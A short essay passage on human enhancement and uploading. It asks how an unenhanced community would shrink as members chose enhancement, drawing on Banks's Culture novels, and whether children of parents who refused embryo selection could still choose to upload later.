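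Such a community would also change as members left. One of Yudkowsky's readers uses departures to explain why the people of the Culture stay human. In Banks's later novels, civilisations can leave for a higher form of existence, and those that want to have already gone. If 1% of an unenhanced community chose enhancement each year and nobody joined, only 37% of the original members would remain after a century, even if none had died. Those who remained would presumably be the most content with their decision to stay unenhanced.

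Their children would have made no decision. Someone whose parents refused embryo selection can't choose better genes for herself later, but she might still be able to upload herself at eighteen. She would be inferior by choice only if she could still upload and her upbringing had taught her enough about it to decide.
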